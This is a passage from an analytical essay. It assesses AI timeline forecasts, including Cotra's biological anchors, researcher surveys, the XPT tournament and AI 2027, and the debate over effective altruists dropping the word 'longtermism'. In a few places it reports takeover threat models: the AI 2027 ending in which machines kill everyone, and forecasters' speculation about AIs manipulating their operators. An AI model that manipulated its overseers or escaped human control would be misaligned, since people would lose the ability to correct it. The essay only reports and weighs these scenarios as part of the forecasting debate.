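Cotra's date was wrong because she underestimated algorithmic progress. She had admitted spending less time on it than on any other main part of the model. She relied chiefly on a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She lowered this to roughly 1.3 times a year because she expected slower progress on a broad, ill-defined goal than on a tidy benchmark. The research group Epoch AI later collected data that put the rate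 for leading models at about 3 times a year. Progress turned out to be faster on hard tasks, because nobody has yet made the easy improvements.

With the other factors included, Cotra had expected effective computation to grow about 3.6 times a year, and it actually grew about 10.7 times. Alexander describes the distance the model had to cover as twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10^12. At a constant rate, the journey takes:

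12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years at the expected rate

12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years at the actual rate

Counting from 2020, that gives 2042 versus 2032. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because she expected spending to grow more slowly once it became a sizeable share of the economy. In 2025 the analyst John Crox did the calculation properly, putting Epoch's figures into a model derived from Cotra's, and got 2030.

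The charge of extrapolation is true, and there is a more serious one that few critics made. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that an impressive-looking model could depend on one or two loosely guessed numbers. He thought the crucial number was the falling price of chips and mentioned algorithms almost as an aside, but his general point was right. Cotra also entered some of these rates as single values instead of ranges, which made the model's forecast overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones forecasters now consider most likely.

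Hype is a poor explanation of this error. The number she chose least carefully made AGI look further off, and she had deliberately adjusted it in that direction. A funder of AI safety that wanted alarming results would have kept the 1.7.

One writer on LessWrong thinks Alexander was too kind. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI needs, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. He may be right, but nobody can check the estimate until someone builds AGI. Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, had agreed with most of the specific criticisms but defended a more modest use of the model in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The evolution anchor makes sense as a ceiling, because people who could repeat all of evolution's computation could presumably find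 something as clever as a person, so the requirement is unlikely to be much higher. That ceiling gives some reason to expect AGI this century, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 2030 and 2060.

### Asking the researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers instead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes its largest survey, conducted in October 2023. The group wrote to everyone it could find who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. It reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Respondents could claim $50.

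The survey asked in two ways when machines would outperform people. One group of 1,714 was asked about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 were asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to ignore jobs in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

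The combined forecast for automating all tasks reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The forecast for automating all occupations reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, although the two events look nearly identical, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks.

Grace and colleagues calculated 2047 and 2116 from averaged forecasts, though people often call them the median answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged all the curves, and took the year when the average passed 50%. Suppose one person is certain that AGI will come in 2035 and another is certain that it will not come before 2100. Their average curve reaches 50% in 2035, even though the second person rules that date out. The published years describe the whole group's spread of opinion and need not match what a typical researcher believes.

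Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of 69 years. Only the first question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The second came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category of answers to that request, with 91, was computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field, where AI has since taken over much of the coding. Picturing real jobs may have made people more cautious. AI Impacts had also found a gap in 2016, when the 352 researchers surveyed for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put full automation 122 years away.

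A smaller change of wording also mattered. Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines outperforming people at every task, and the others gave the chance for years the researchers had chosen. The 50% point was 17 years away under the first method and 34 years away under the second. The headline date of 2047 combines the two.

Forecasts had also been oddly stable for years. The combined date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, even though GPT-3 had arrived in between. A separate 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also gave 2060, using a slightly easier definition. Then, in the fourteen months around the launch of ChatGPT, the combined date moved by thirteen years. Researchers who were tracking progress closely would have changed their forecasts gradually over the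 whole period.

### Who replied, and to what

The most quoted result of these surveys became the popular claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction. In April 2023 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traced the claim to the 2022 survey. Only 17% of the researchers who received that survey had replied, and 162 of them had answered the relevant question, so "half of AI researchers" meant about 81 people.

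The 2023 survey had more respondents but the same problem with wording. The question covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so someone who expected people to live comfortably but permanently without power could give the same answer as someone who expected them all to die. Advocates who quote the result as a probability of extinction leave out disempowerment.

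Grace and colleagues also report a result that casts doubt on the numbers. They asked 1,321 people for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked a different group of 661 people for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause that outcome, and the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause it, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways together. No individual gave contradictory answers, since each answered only one of the questions, but the two groups' medians are inconsistent. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether they had first seen examples of low-probability events.

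Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected complaints from people who had received the 2023 questionnaire. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read it and declined, partly because some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because nobody had specified a mechanism for extinction. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", said the organisers had left out AI ethics conferences, including FAccT. Others noted that AI Impacts had taken money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds.

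Dietterich's objection applies to the questions about good and bad outcomes, not the ones about dates, where respondents could answer "never" (which the researchers recorded as 100 million years). On bias, AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the team hid the topic in the invitations so that worried people would not be more likely to accept, and paid respondents to attract people who were indifferent to it. Katja Grace, who led the work, told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct. The team also checked whether respondents differed from non-respondents and found no large differences.

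A representative sample doesn't make the extinction figures reliable, because they are still guesses. Suspected bias is easier to check in the timeline forecasts. If researchers worried about extinction had dominated the sample, their forecasts of near-term AI capabilities should have been too early.

### Probabilities without a track record

In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished forecasts of existential risk from forecasts of AI's test scores and economic effects in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They objected only to the use of the first kind in policy. They argued that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on a probability that nobody can justify to the people the restrictions would hurt, such as companies and researchers who use open models.

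Insurers estimate the chance of a car accident by counting past accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no such class. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither helps predict whether somebody will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Astronomers combine observation with theory to estimate the danger from asteroids larger than any they have seen hit the Earth. They have recorded thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls as size rises, and can use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI has no equivalent theory. Cotra's comparison with the brain was an attempt to provide one, but only for when AGI would arrive.

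People might still trust a forecaster's own judgement if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with a thought experiment about two forecasters. One knows the true probability of every event and reports it. The other also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%, and so would put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, ten thousand times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to find out which is better.

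They assume that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two forecasters then disagree about only one event in a hundred, and on those the difference in score is slight. Writing ε for the 1% floor, the average gap under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard method, is about ε², or 0.0001. Luck makes any single score vary much more than that, with a variance of about 0.1, and over N forecasts the noise in the average is:

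√(0.1 ÷ N)

For this to fall well below 0.0001, N must be around 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million forecasts. Under the other common rule, the Brier score, N must be about a trillion. No one will ever compile such a record, so someone who is excellent at predicting elections may overestimate the probability of rare disasters by a factor of thousands without anyone noticing.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought the forecasts would tend to be too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, which makes higher answers safer. They suspected that giving a high number had also become a way to show commitment within the AI safety community.

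These arguments don't support low estimates either. If it takes a hundred million forecasts to tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk, then nobody has the track record to back the one-in-a-million estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor knew this. They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and recommended policies that would do good at every level of risk. One reader asked whether such policies should also work if the risk is high. The essay leaves that question open, and it matters because a policy that does some good at every level of risk may still be far too weak if the risk is high.

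A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that numbers at least make forecasters accountable, because people can track who predicts AI's progress well. That is true for forecasts of capabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor said much the same, but nobody can track who predicts extinction well.

In 2024 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but considered it unimportant because Metaculus defined parity as performance on graduate exams. They wrote that if they believed such a forecast about real AGI, they would support making its safe arrival a global priority.

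### Bad forecasts and late dates

Some people concluded that because the forecasts were weak, AGI must be a long way off. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", the reasoning that because nobody can be sure, everything will be normal. Learning that a forecast is worthless widens the range of possible dates but gives no reason to shift that range later.

In 2020, Cotra's 169-page report put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 15%. Someone who assumed only that AGI would arrive within the next hundred years, with every year equally likely, would have put it at 16%.

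Ignorance does not always produce that answer. Someone who spread the chance evenly over a thousand years would get 1.6%, and someone who believes AGI impossible would get zero. The choice of a century is itself a guess about the world. A critic may reject it, but then has to give a reason for a longer period, and the forecasters' sloppiness is not one. Bender had a reason, that language models only imitate, but it failed in 2026. Sloppiness can also make a forecast too late. Cotra's critics were right that she was guessing, and when someone replaced the guess with measurements, the date moved about twenty years closer.

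### Capability

The dates of many forecasts about specific AI abilities have now passed, and progress was mostly faster than predicted. The best collection comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, 169 people made predictions, debated them in teams and revised them. Eighty were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of forecasting ordinary political and economic questions, and 89 were experts in particular dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

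*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-range questions resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Language models scored much higher than either group expected on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the time one did. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, solving five of the six problems.

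| Forecast | What the forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from better algorithms (Cotra, 2020) | About 1.3 times | About 3 times, as Astral Codex Ten reports |
| AI gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 (superforecasters, 2022) | 2.3% chance | July 2025 |
| AI that proves theorems fit for top mathematics journals (Grace and colleagues, 2023) | Even chance by 2045 | 2026 |
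| AI that solves a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list (Grace and colleagues, 2023) | Even chance by 2050 | November 2026 |

The last entry refers to the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem that mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. The proof came with AI's help, 24 years before the date by which the researchers had given it even odds. It was not an isolated result. "Quantifying the mathocalypse", a December 2026 LessWrong analysis by djbinder, counted 32 of the hundred most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025.

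Test scores rose just as fast. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the tier's research-grade problems. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about exams applies to FrontierMath too, because mathematics is unusually easy to check and a model can practise on it endlessly. People who expected the curve to flatten were wrong about mathematics, but a high score there does not show that the same model could run a clinic or a building site.

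More faithful extrapolation would have improved the forecasts only up to a point. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published "Perplexity and Intelligence", which records how well successive base models predict text they have not seen, in this case the company's own code. METR calculated the sharp acceleration for 2026 from those data. A forecaster who had drawn a straight line through the earlier years would have been too cautious, and one who had trusted the usual scaling laws would have been more cautious still. The figures cover only one company and one kind of text, but they show the weakness of extrapolation that critics talked about, a trend that suddenly breaks, although this break was upwards.

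### AGI

Not every forecast was too slow. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario written with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. In early 2027 a fictional company builds an AI that outperforms its best programmers. It sets hundreds of thousands of copies to work on AI research and has a superintelligence by the end of the year. The scenario has two endings, and in one of them the machines kill everyone. When it was published, Kokotajlo already thought 2028 was more likely than 2027.

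Its authors have since moved their forecast both later and earlier. At the end of 2025 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, released a new model that put the full automation of programming several years later, mainly because they now expected a smaller speed-up from AI systems that could do only part of the job. Reviewing their predictions for 2025, they judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. In the spring of 2026 they moved the date about a year and a half earlier. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap on computing power makes sense only if an intelligence explosion might be close.

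Forecasters should revise a forecast when the evidence changes, and the revisions towards a later date are hard to reconcile with hype. But a date that moves several years later and then more than a year earlier within six months is an opinion, and policymakers who planned for 2027 because they had read a vivid story about it mistook that opinion for a measurement. Nobody can fully score the story yet, because its decisive events take place in 2027.

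The later forecasts, from 2026, mostly give near dates. In February Alexander described the current discussion as running from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates given only by people who expect today's methods to fail. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international ban on frontier AI development, rejected the charge of hype in March. MIRI's *The AI Doc* (2026) says that the companies have a good chance of building AI more intelligent than any human, and that the timescale is "months or years", not decades. Sam Altman of OpenAI was vaguer in September, when he said that models were becoming "superhuman in many of their capabilities", in an interview quoted by Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). OpenAI's November post said that an avalanche of advances in training, like the one mathematics had just been through, could come as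 early as 2027.

All of these people have a stake. MIRI wants governments to act and OpenAI wants customers and investors, and a near date suits both. Their stake is a good reason to look for evidence elsewhere, though it isn't evidence against a near date. Some of the best evidence comes from people with the opposite incentive or none, such as the superforecasters, who were paid for accuracy and tended to forecast later dates.

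AGI looks more distant when judged by AI's effect on the economy. Cotra's threshold for transformative AI works out to economic growth of about 32% a year, and the figures for 2026 show nothing like it. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 37% of the companies it surveyed reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. Gallup found in November that 16% of American employees use it daily.

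The share of firms seeing a profit did not change over roughly the same period in which the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from 5% to almost 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted this kind of lag, and so far their view has fit the economy better than forecasts of explosive growth have. The lag is weaker evidence about the systems' abilities. A company can have a machine that outperforms its researchers before its customers have worked out how to use last year's model, and the dangers that Nanda and Carlsmith described begin in the laboratory. Physical work is a clearer obstacle to meeting any definition of AGI that includes every task. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

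The surveyed researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at everything by 2027, which looks too high because robots still lag behind people at physical work. They gave a 50% chance by 2047, which many people considered reckless in 2023 but is now among the later dates forecasters discuss.

### Catastrophe

A correct forecast of AI capability would make a forecast of catastrophe somewhat more credible if the same people had made both by the same method, but they did not. Cotra forecast only when transformative AI would arrive. The tournament's participants estimated the risk of extinction, but Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found ordinary speculation, without quantitative models, about machines that manipulate their operators or cool the planet to benefit their chips.

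Their estimates therefore varied widely. For extinction by AI before 2100, the AI experts' median estimate was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, but few had changed their minds.

Axios reported in September 2026 that there is still no scientific way to determine the odds of disaster, and that insiders who quote a "p(doom)", their personal estimate of those odds, mean different things by disaster. Some mean that everyone dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation. People also interpret the numbers differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

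*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what would cause what, and rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast is a narrow sample, heavy with technologists, but the finding supports the idea that better evidence could narrow the gap, at least for the audience.

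The evidence on the speed of AI progress favours the pessimists. The superforecasters gave the lowest estimates of extinction risk and also underestimated AI's progress the most, so their low estimates may have come partly from expecting slow progress. But correcting their timelines would close only a small part of the gap with the experts. If they had thought AGI 50% likely by 2100 and now considered it certain, their estimate would double from 0.38% to 0.76%, which is still about a quarter of the experts' median. The rest of the disagreement is about what AGI would do once it existed, and none of the 38 questions that have been resolved was about that.

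## Whether dropping "longtermism" hid unchanged commitments

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction against results, so people reasonably ask who is making it and why. Some critics answer that the forecasters are longtermists who have learned not to say so. They claim that organisations changed the label, did so for the sake of their image, concealed the change, and still let the old commitments decide what they fund. Only the last claim is about where donors' money goes. A fund could quietly change its name to improve its image and still pay for work that people would support out of concern for their own survival.

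### How longtermists sold the word

The first complaints, in 2022, were about how longtermists promoted the word, because they had not yet begun to drop it. That September, while MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* was getting wide press coverage, Torres (2022) accused him in *Selling "longtermism"* of hiding a strong doctrine behind a mild definition. Émile Torres is a former longtermist who came to think the idea dangerous.

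In 2019, MacAskill weighed early versions of his definitions of ordinary and strong longtermism on the EA Forum, an effective altruist website. He had more sympathy for the strong version and thought it "probably right", but he chose the milder one. He explained that much of the public, including policymakers and business leaders, found it attractive, and that longtermists would achieve most of what they wanted if people accepted it. Torres concluded that he had chosen it for marketing reasons.

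MacAskill's own explanation supports Torres on this point. In 2022 he also said he was more confident of the weaker claim, which is a normal reason for a philosopher to prefer it. But he returned to the marketing argument when he added that promoting the weaker claim "gets almost all the value", because strong longtermism usually recommends the same actions.

MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves had written that the Milky Way might one day hold some 10^45 digital people, conscious beings living in computer simulations, but *What We Owe the Future* barely mentions them. When a Reddit user asked about this, MacAskill replied that he had run out of space. Torres also suspected, on less evidence, that MacAskill thought the idea too strange for the general public. This is plausible but remains a guess.

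Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years reading what effective altruists wrote online, without taking part, and analysed 4,836 texts. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, Gleiberman (2023) concluded that the movement had always talked to newcomers and the public about global poverty, while committed members discussed AI, extinction and the enhancement of the human species. She argued that the two groups also understood the same words differently. To the public, "impartiality" meant that a child in a distant country matters as much as one nearby, but to committed members it meant mainly that a person born in a million years matters as much as one alive today.

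Some of her quotations are hard to dismiss. In 2011 a leader of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity, advised under a pseudonym that the staff of a new careers service should talk about lives saved "with their public face" and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". In 2015 Scott Alexander wrote that even supporters of AI risk charities like himself "should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Jan Kulveit, who had joined in 2016 and welcomed the focus on the far future, said that the gap between the public material and the inner discussions reminded him, with some exaggeration, of "a conspiracy or a church". Gleiberman nevertheless did not doubt that everyone involved sincerely believed they were doing good.

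In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt drew on Gleiberman's work and went further, calling effective altruism a Trojan horse and writing that its founders had planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members. The quotations show that influential people recommended this strategy, but not that everyone agreed to it. In 2017 Ozy Brennan, a blogger in the movement, complained that people who gave only to an AI charity were writing introductions full of poverty examples, and urged effective altruists to say plainly which cause they thought best. By 2019 a guide for local groups was warning organisers that newcomers might feel tricked if they heard only about poverty.

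Gleiberman and Weiss-Blatt described a switch from poverty to AI, which the near-term case of 2022 partly reversed. Alexander wanted supporters to keep quiet about AI risk in 2015 and to open with it in 2022. Anyone who followed both pieces of advice became more open about the cause but less so about the philosophy. Gleiberman also regards "longtermism" as a rebranding of ideas that Nick Bostrom and others put forward in the early 2000s. On her account, people who stopped using the word were returning to something like Bostrom's older vocabulary of existential risk.

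### TESCREAL

*Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, an essay by Timnit Gebru, appeared in Wired in November 2022, the month the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and effective altruism lost one of its largest donors. Gebru argued that effective altruists had influenced AI research in a way that created a race to develop harmful systems. She objected to how the movement used its influence, whatever it called its beliefs.

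Gebru and Torres widened the argument in a 2024 paper on what they called the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. Extropians and cosmists look forward to new kinds of minds spreading through space. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and rationalists try to improve how people reason. At a Truthdig event, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said that figures like Bostrom had ties to so many of these movements that naming them all throughout the paper became unmanageable.

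In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI, who use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

If Gebru and Torres are right, dropping the word "longtermism" changes very little, because longtermism is only one of the eight letters in TESCREAL, their acronym for a group of related ideologies. Someone who stops using the word may still be a rationalist, an effective altruist and a believer in superhuman machines. This makes the label hard to escape and the theory hard to test. To make it testable, Gebru and Torres would need to say what a person must give up before the label stops applying.

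Brennan answered them in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine that Gleiberman lists among the movement's own projects. Brennan allowed that the acronym helps outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without stating them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up, both think that AI will shape the future more than almost any other technology and that human minds are not unique. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats, who have different programmes but share a belief in elections and free speech that would be obvious to a medieval peasant. An effective altruist may worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and Brennan thought Torres wrote as if anyone who held one of the seven beliefs held them all.

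Brennan also replied that all social movements do the things Torres had found sinister, such as raising money, courting influential people and advising members how to talk to journalists. That is true of most of these activities, but it is a less persuasive defence of telling newcomers about malaria while hoping they will end up working on AI, a practice Brennan had criticised in 2017.

Brennan argued that the dispute over priorities is about facts. Torres feared that longtermists would neglect climate change, but the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that it causes human extinction at one in a thousand. Anyone who accepted that figure and gave future generations enormous weight would have to consider banning aeroplanes for a while. Longtermists think other dangers are larger, so they don't campaign for a ban. People who believe that AI might kill everyone within 30 years worry more about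 AI. Brennan concluded that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it".

### Zabel's memo and MacAskill's objection

The most direct complaints about dropping the word "longtermism" came from effective altruists, who could see organisations changing their vocabulary. Outside critics usually argued instead that longtermism was present even where the word was missing, as Mark Alfano did when he found an allusion to it in the pause letter.

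Claire Zabel was an early advocate of the change. She led a team at Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, that recruited longtermist effective altruists. In July 2022 she wrote a memo for people attending a retreat, and she published it on the EA Forum the following June as *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel 2023). She concluded that neither effective altruism nor longtermism was any longer a "crux" for working on existential risk, meaning a belief on which the decision depends. She wrote that colleagues were making "increasingly awkward and convoluted rhetorical maneuvers" to keep using the two words as labels for their allies.

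Zabel asked readers to imagine waking up without their memories and then hearing the arguments that extinction might be close. She thought they would recruit help by telling people that they and their families might die because a small group was being reckless with technology, rather than by starting with moral philosophy about the far future. She thought this message was both true and more effective. She also thought the case for it had been much weaker ten years earlier, when such dangers seemed less likely to arise soon, and that advances in AI were the main reason it had grown stronger.

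Zabel counted honesty among the arguments for the change. She found it "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism in general while expecting them to end up at one particular conclusion. A commenter agreed but added that it might also be dishonest to win people over "on grounds we don't ourselves find to be the most compelling". The commenter suggested that speakers be open about their own views while making clear that they were addressing people with different ones.

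Zabel acknowledged that the two aims might diverge. For example, the wellbeing of digital minds might turn out to matter more than preventing misaligned AI, and to conflict with it. A longtermist might then switch to helping digital minds, but someone who had joined to save their family would not. Zabel recognised that such recruits would be less useful from an effective altruist's point of view, but she thought the advantages of reaching them outweighed this drawback.

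MacAskill had raised the same problem as an objection in 2022, in a comment under Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He was nervous about any plan that did not promote what its advocates "fundamentally believe or care about", or at least a weaker version of it. The best means to a goal may change, he argued, and people who have learned only about the means will not change with it. His example was telling people to eat less meat for their health. Some may replace beef with chicken, which does not help animals, since one cow provides as much meat as many chickens.

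He foresaw three ways in which the near-term message could go wrong:

- AI progress might slow down, so that the danger no longer seemed close. The recruits would then drift away, and the people who had warned them would lose credibility.
- People who cared only about the present might decide that AI's benefits to them, perhaps including digital immortality, outweighed a small risk. They would then want companies to go faster.
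- The movement might neglect futures in which people control AI but use it to fix bad values in place for good. MacAskill thought that a large part of what the future could be worth would be lost in this way.

Progress sped up, so the first has not happened. MacAskill himself called the second a common view in Silicon Valley. In the same comment, he said he strongly believed that global catastrophic risk was enormously important even in the near term, and that a sane world would do far more about it even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. The near-term argument was not his own main reason, but he thought it was sound, which makes the charge of insincerity harder to sustain.

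### The renamings of 2023

By late 2023 several organisations had renamed themselves or their funds. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, collected examples on the EA Forum. Open Philanthropy had renamed its "EA Community Growth (Longtermism)" team "GCR Capacity Building" (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). The Longtermism Fund, run by Giving What We Can and the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, had become the Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can had also named a new fund "Risk and Resilience". Barnes also cited Zabel's post and his own conversations with people in the field.

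Barnes, who called himself "mildly against" the shift and "pretty uncertain", guessed that public relations had driven it almost entirely. He expected it to bring in more money and people, which a longtermist should welcome. But he thought it wrong to persuade people to do something for one reason while wanting them to do it for another, undisclosed reason. If organisations had changed their language only for marketing and kept the same motives, that felt "somewhat deceptive" to him. He also found it disorienting that a community which had loudly promoted the word "longtermism" in 2022 had more or less disowned it a year later with little explanation.

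Vanessa Kosoy, a technical AI safety researcher, objected to the phrase "PR concerns" because it implied that everyone doing the work was a longtermist and that talk of catastrophe was meant for outsiders. She was not a longtermist and expected to have more colleagues like her, so the broader wording accurately described a mixed group. She had already written under Zabel's post that she valued herself and the people around her far more than strangers and rejected utilitarianism. She had still made reducing the danger from AI her life's mission, mainly because "otherwise we are all going to die".

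Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, finds longtermism compelling and was disappointed by the shift. Speaking for his organisation, he said its new wording "really was not based on PR". The organisation had found the arguments in posts like Zabel's persuasive, and it wanted a category that would suit donors with different values, including those who wanted to protect future generations and those who feared a catastrophe in the next few decades. Townsend said it had stopped handling communications for the Longtermism Fund so that it could judge Longview's grants more independently.

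Zabel replied that for her the change was not mostly about image, and offered her summer 2022 draft as evidence. She said shorter AI timelines had since made her favour the term "global catastrophic risk" considerably more. Another effective altruist, who posts as Arepo, thought Barnes had the problem backwards and that the dishonest part was the earlier argument by Alexander and Nanda. They had appealed to people's fear of dying, though their movement cared mainly about disasters that kill practically everyone and much less about those that would kill you but leave most others alive.

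### Label and motive

Organisations did change the label, though less completely than Barnes's list suggests. Zabel thought people were overextending "longtermism" but wanted to keep using it where it was the best term. MacAskill did not give it up. Academics later published a collection called *Essays on Longtermism*, and the EA Forum ran a contest for posts about it. Arepo doubted there had been much of a shift, since the movement's central organisations still seemed to favour longtermist projects. The word remained in use in philosophy but became less common in the names of teams and funds, which donors and job applicants see.

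Image was one motive, and there is good evidence for others. Alexander had openly said that one advantage of his wording was that it would prevent attacks on the speaker for neglecting people who are suffering now. MacAskill reported tests by the research group Rethink Priorities in which the public preferred "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" to "existential risk". Open Philanthropy later used the initials of one of the two preferred phrases to name its team. That doesn't prove why it chose the name, but the people choosing new names had access to information about which ones the public liked.

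Zabel's draft predates the fall of FTX by about four months, so it can't have been a response to the scandal. But most of the changes on Barnes's list came after the scandal, and organisations may have adopted the idea for a different reason than the one it was proposed for. David Moss of Rethink Priorities knew of no research that had directly tested whether the new approach was better for public relations, and he said that the results of such tests were often surprising. If organisations changed their names to improve their image, they were guessing that it would work.

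These organisations could also have dropped "longtermism" both to look good and to be accurate. By 2023 many people at them were chiefly worried about AI arriving soon. Zabel complained that the word suggested sustainability and far-off concerns, which was "pretty misleading if we're worried about imminent transformative tech".

### Whether anyone hid the change

Nanda, Alexander and Zabel all argued for the new wording in public, under their own names or a famous pseudonym, which people trying to conceal a change of message do not usually do. Barnes's complaint appeared on the same website as the posts he criticized. Giving What We Can had published its reasons, which mentioned both donors who cared about future generations and donors who did not. That meets the standard of the commenter who wanted speakers to be open about their own views.

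This is only a partial defence, because Gleiberman's study relies on the EA Forum being both open to everyone and seldom read by outsiders. The movement did little to tell outsiders about the change, although anyone who looked could find it. A member of the public who came across an "Emerging Challenges Fund" would have no reason to search for the debate behind its name.

The philosopher Jeff Sebo describes this middle position by suggesting that effective altruism is "partly esoteric" (Sebo 2024), because people who want to do the most good possible have to use that aim to choose nearer aims and then pursue those. Someone who works to prevent an AI disaster for the sake of distant generations, but usually thinks and talks about saving people now alive, fits the description. She is not lying if she really wants to save them. Similarly, a doctor may believe in vaccination because it protects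 the whole population and still truthfully tell a patient that it will protect him.

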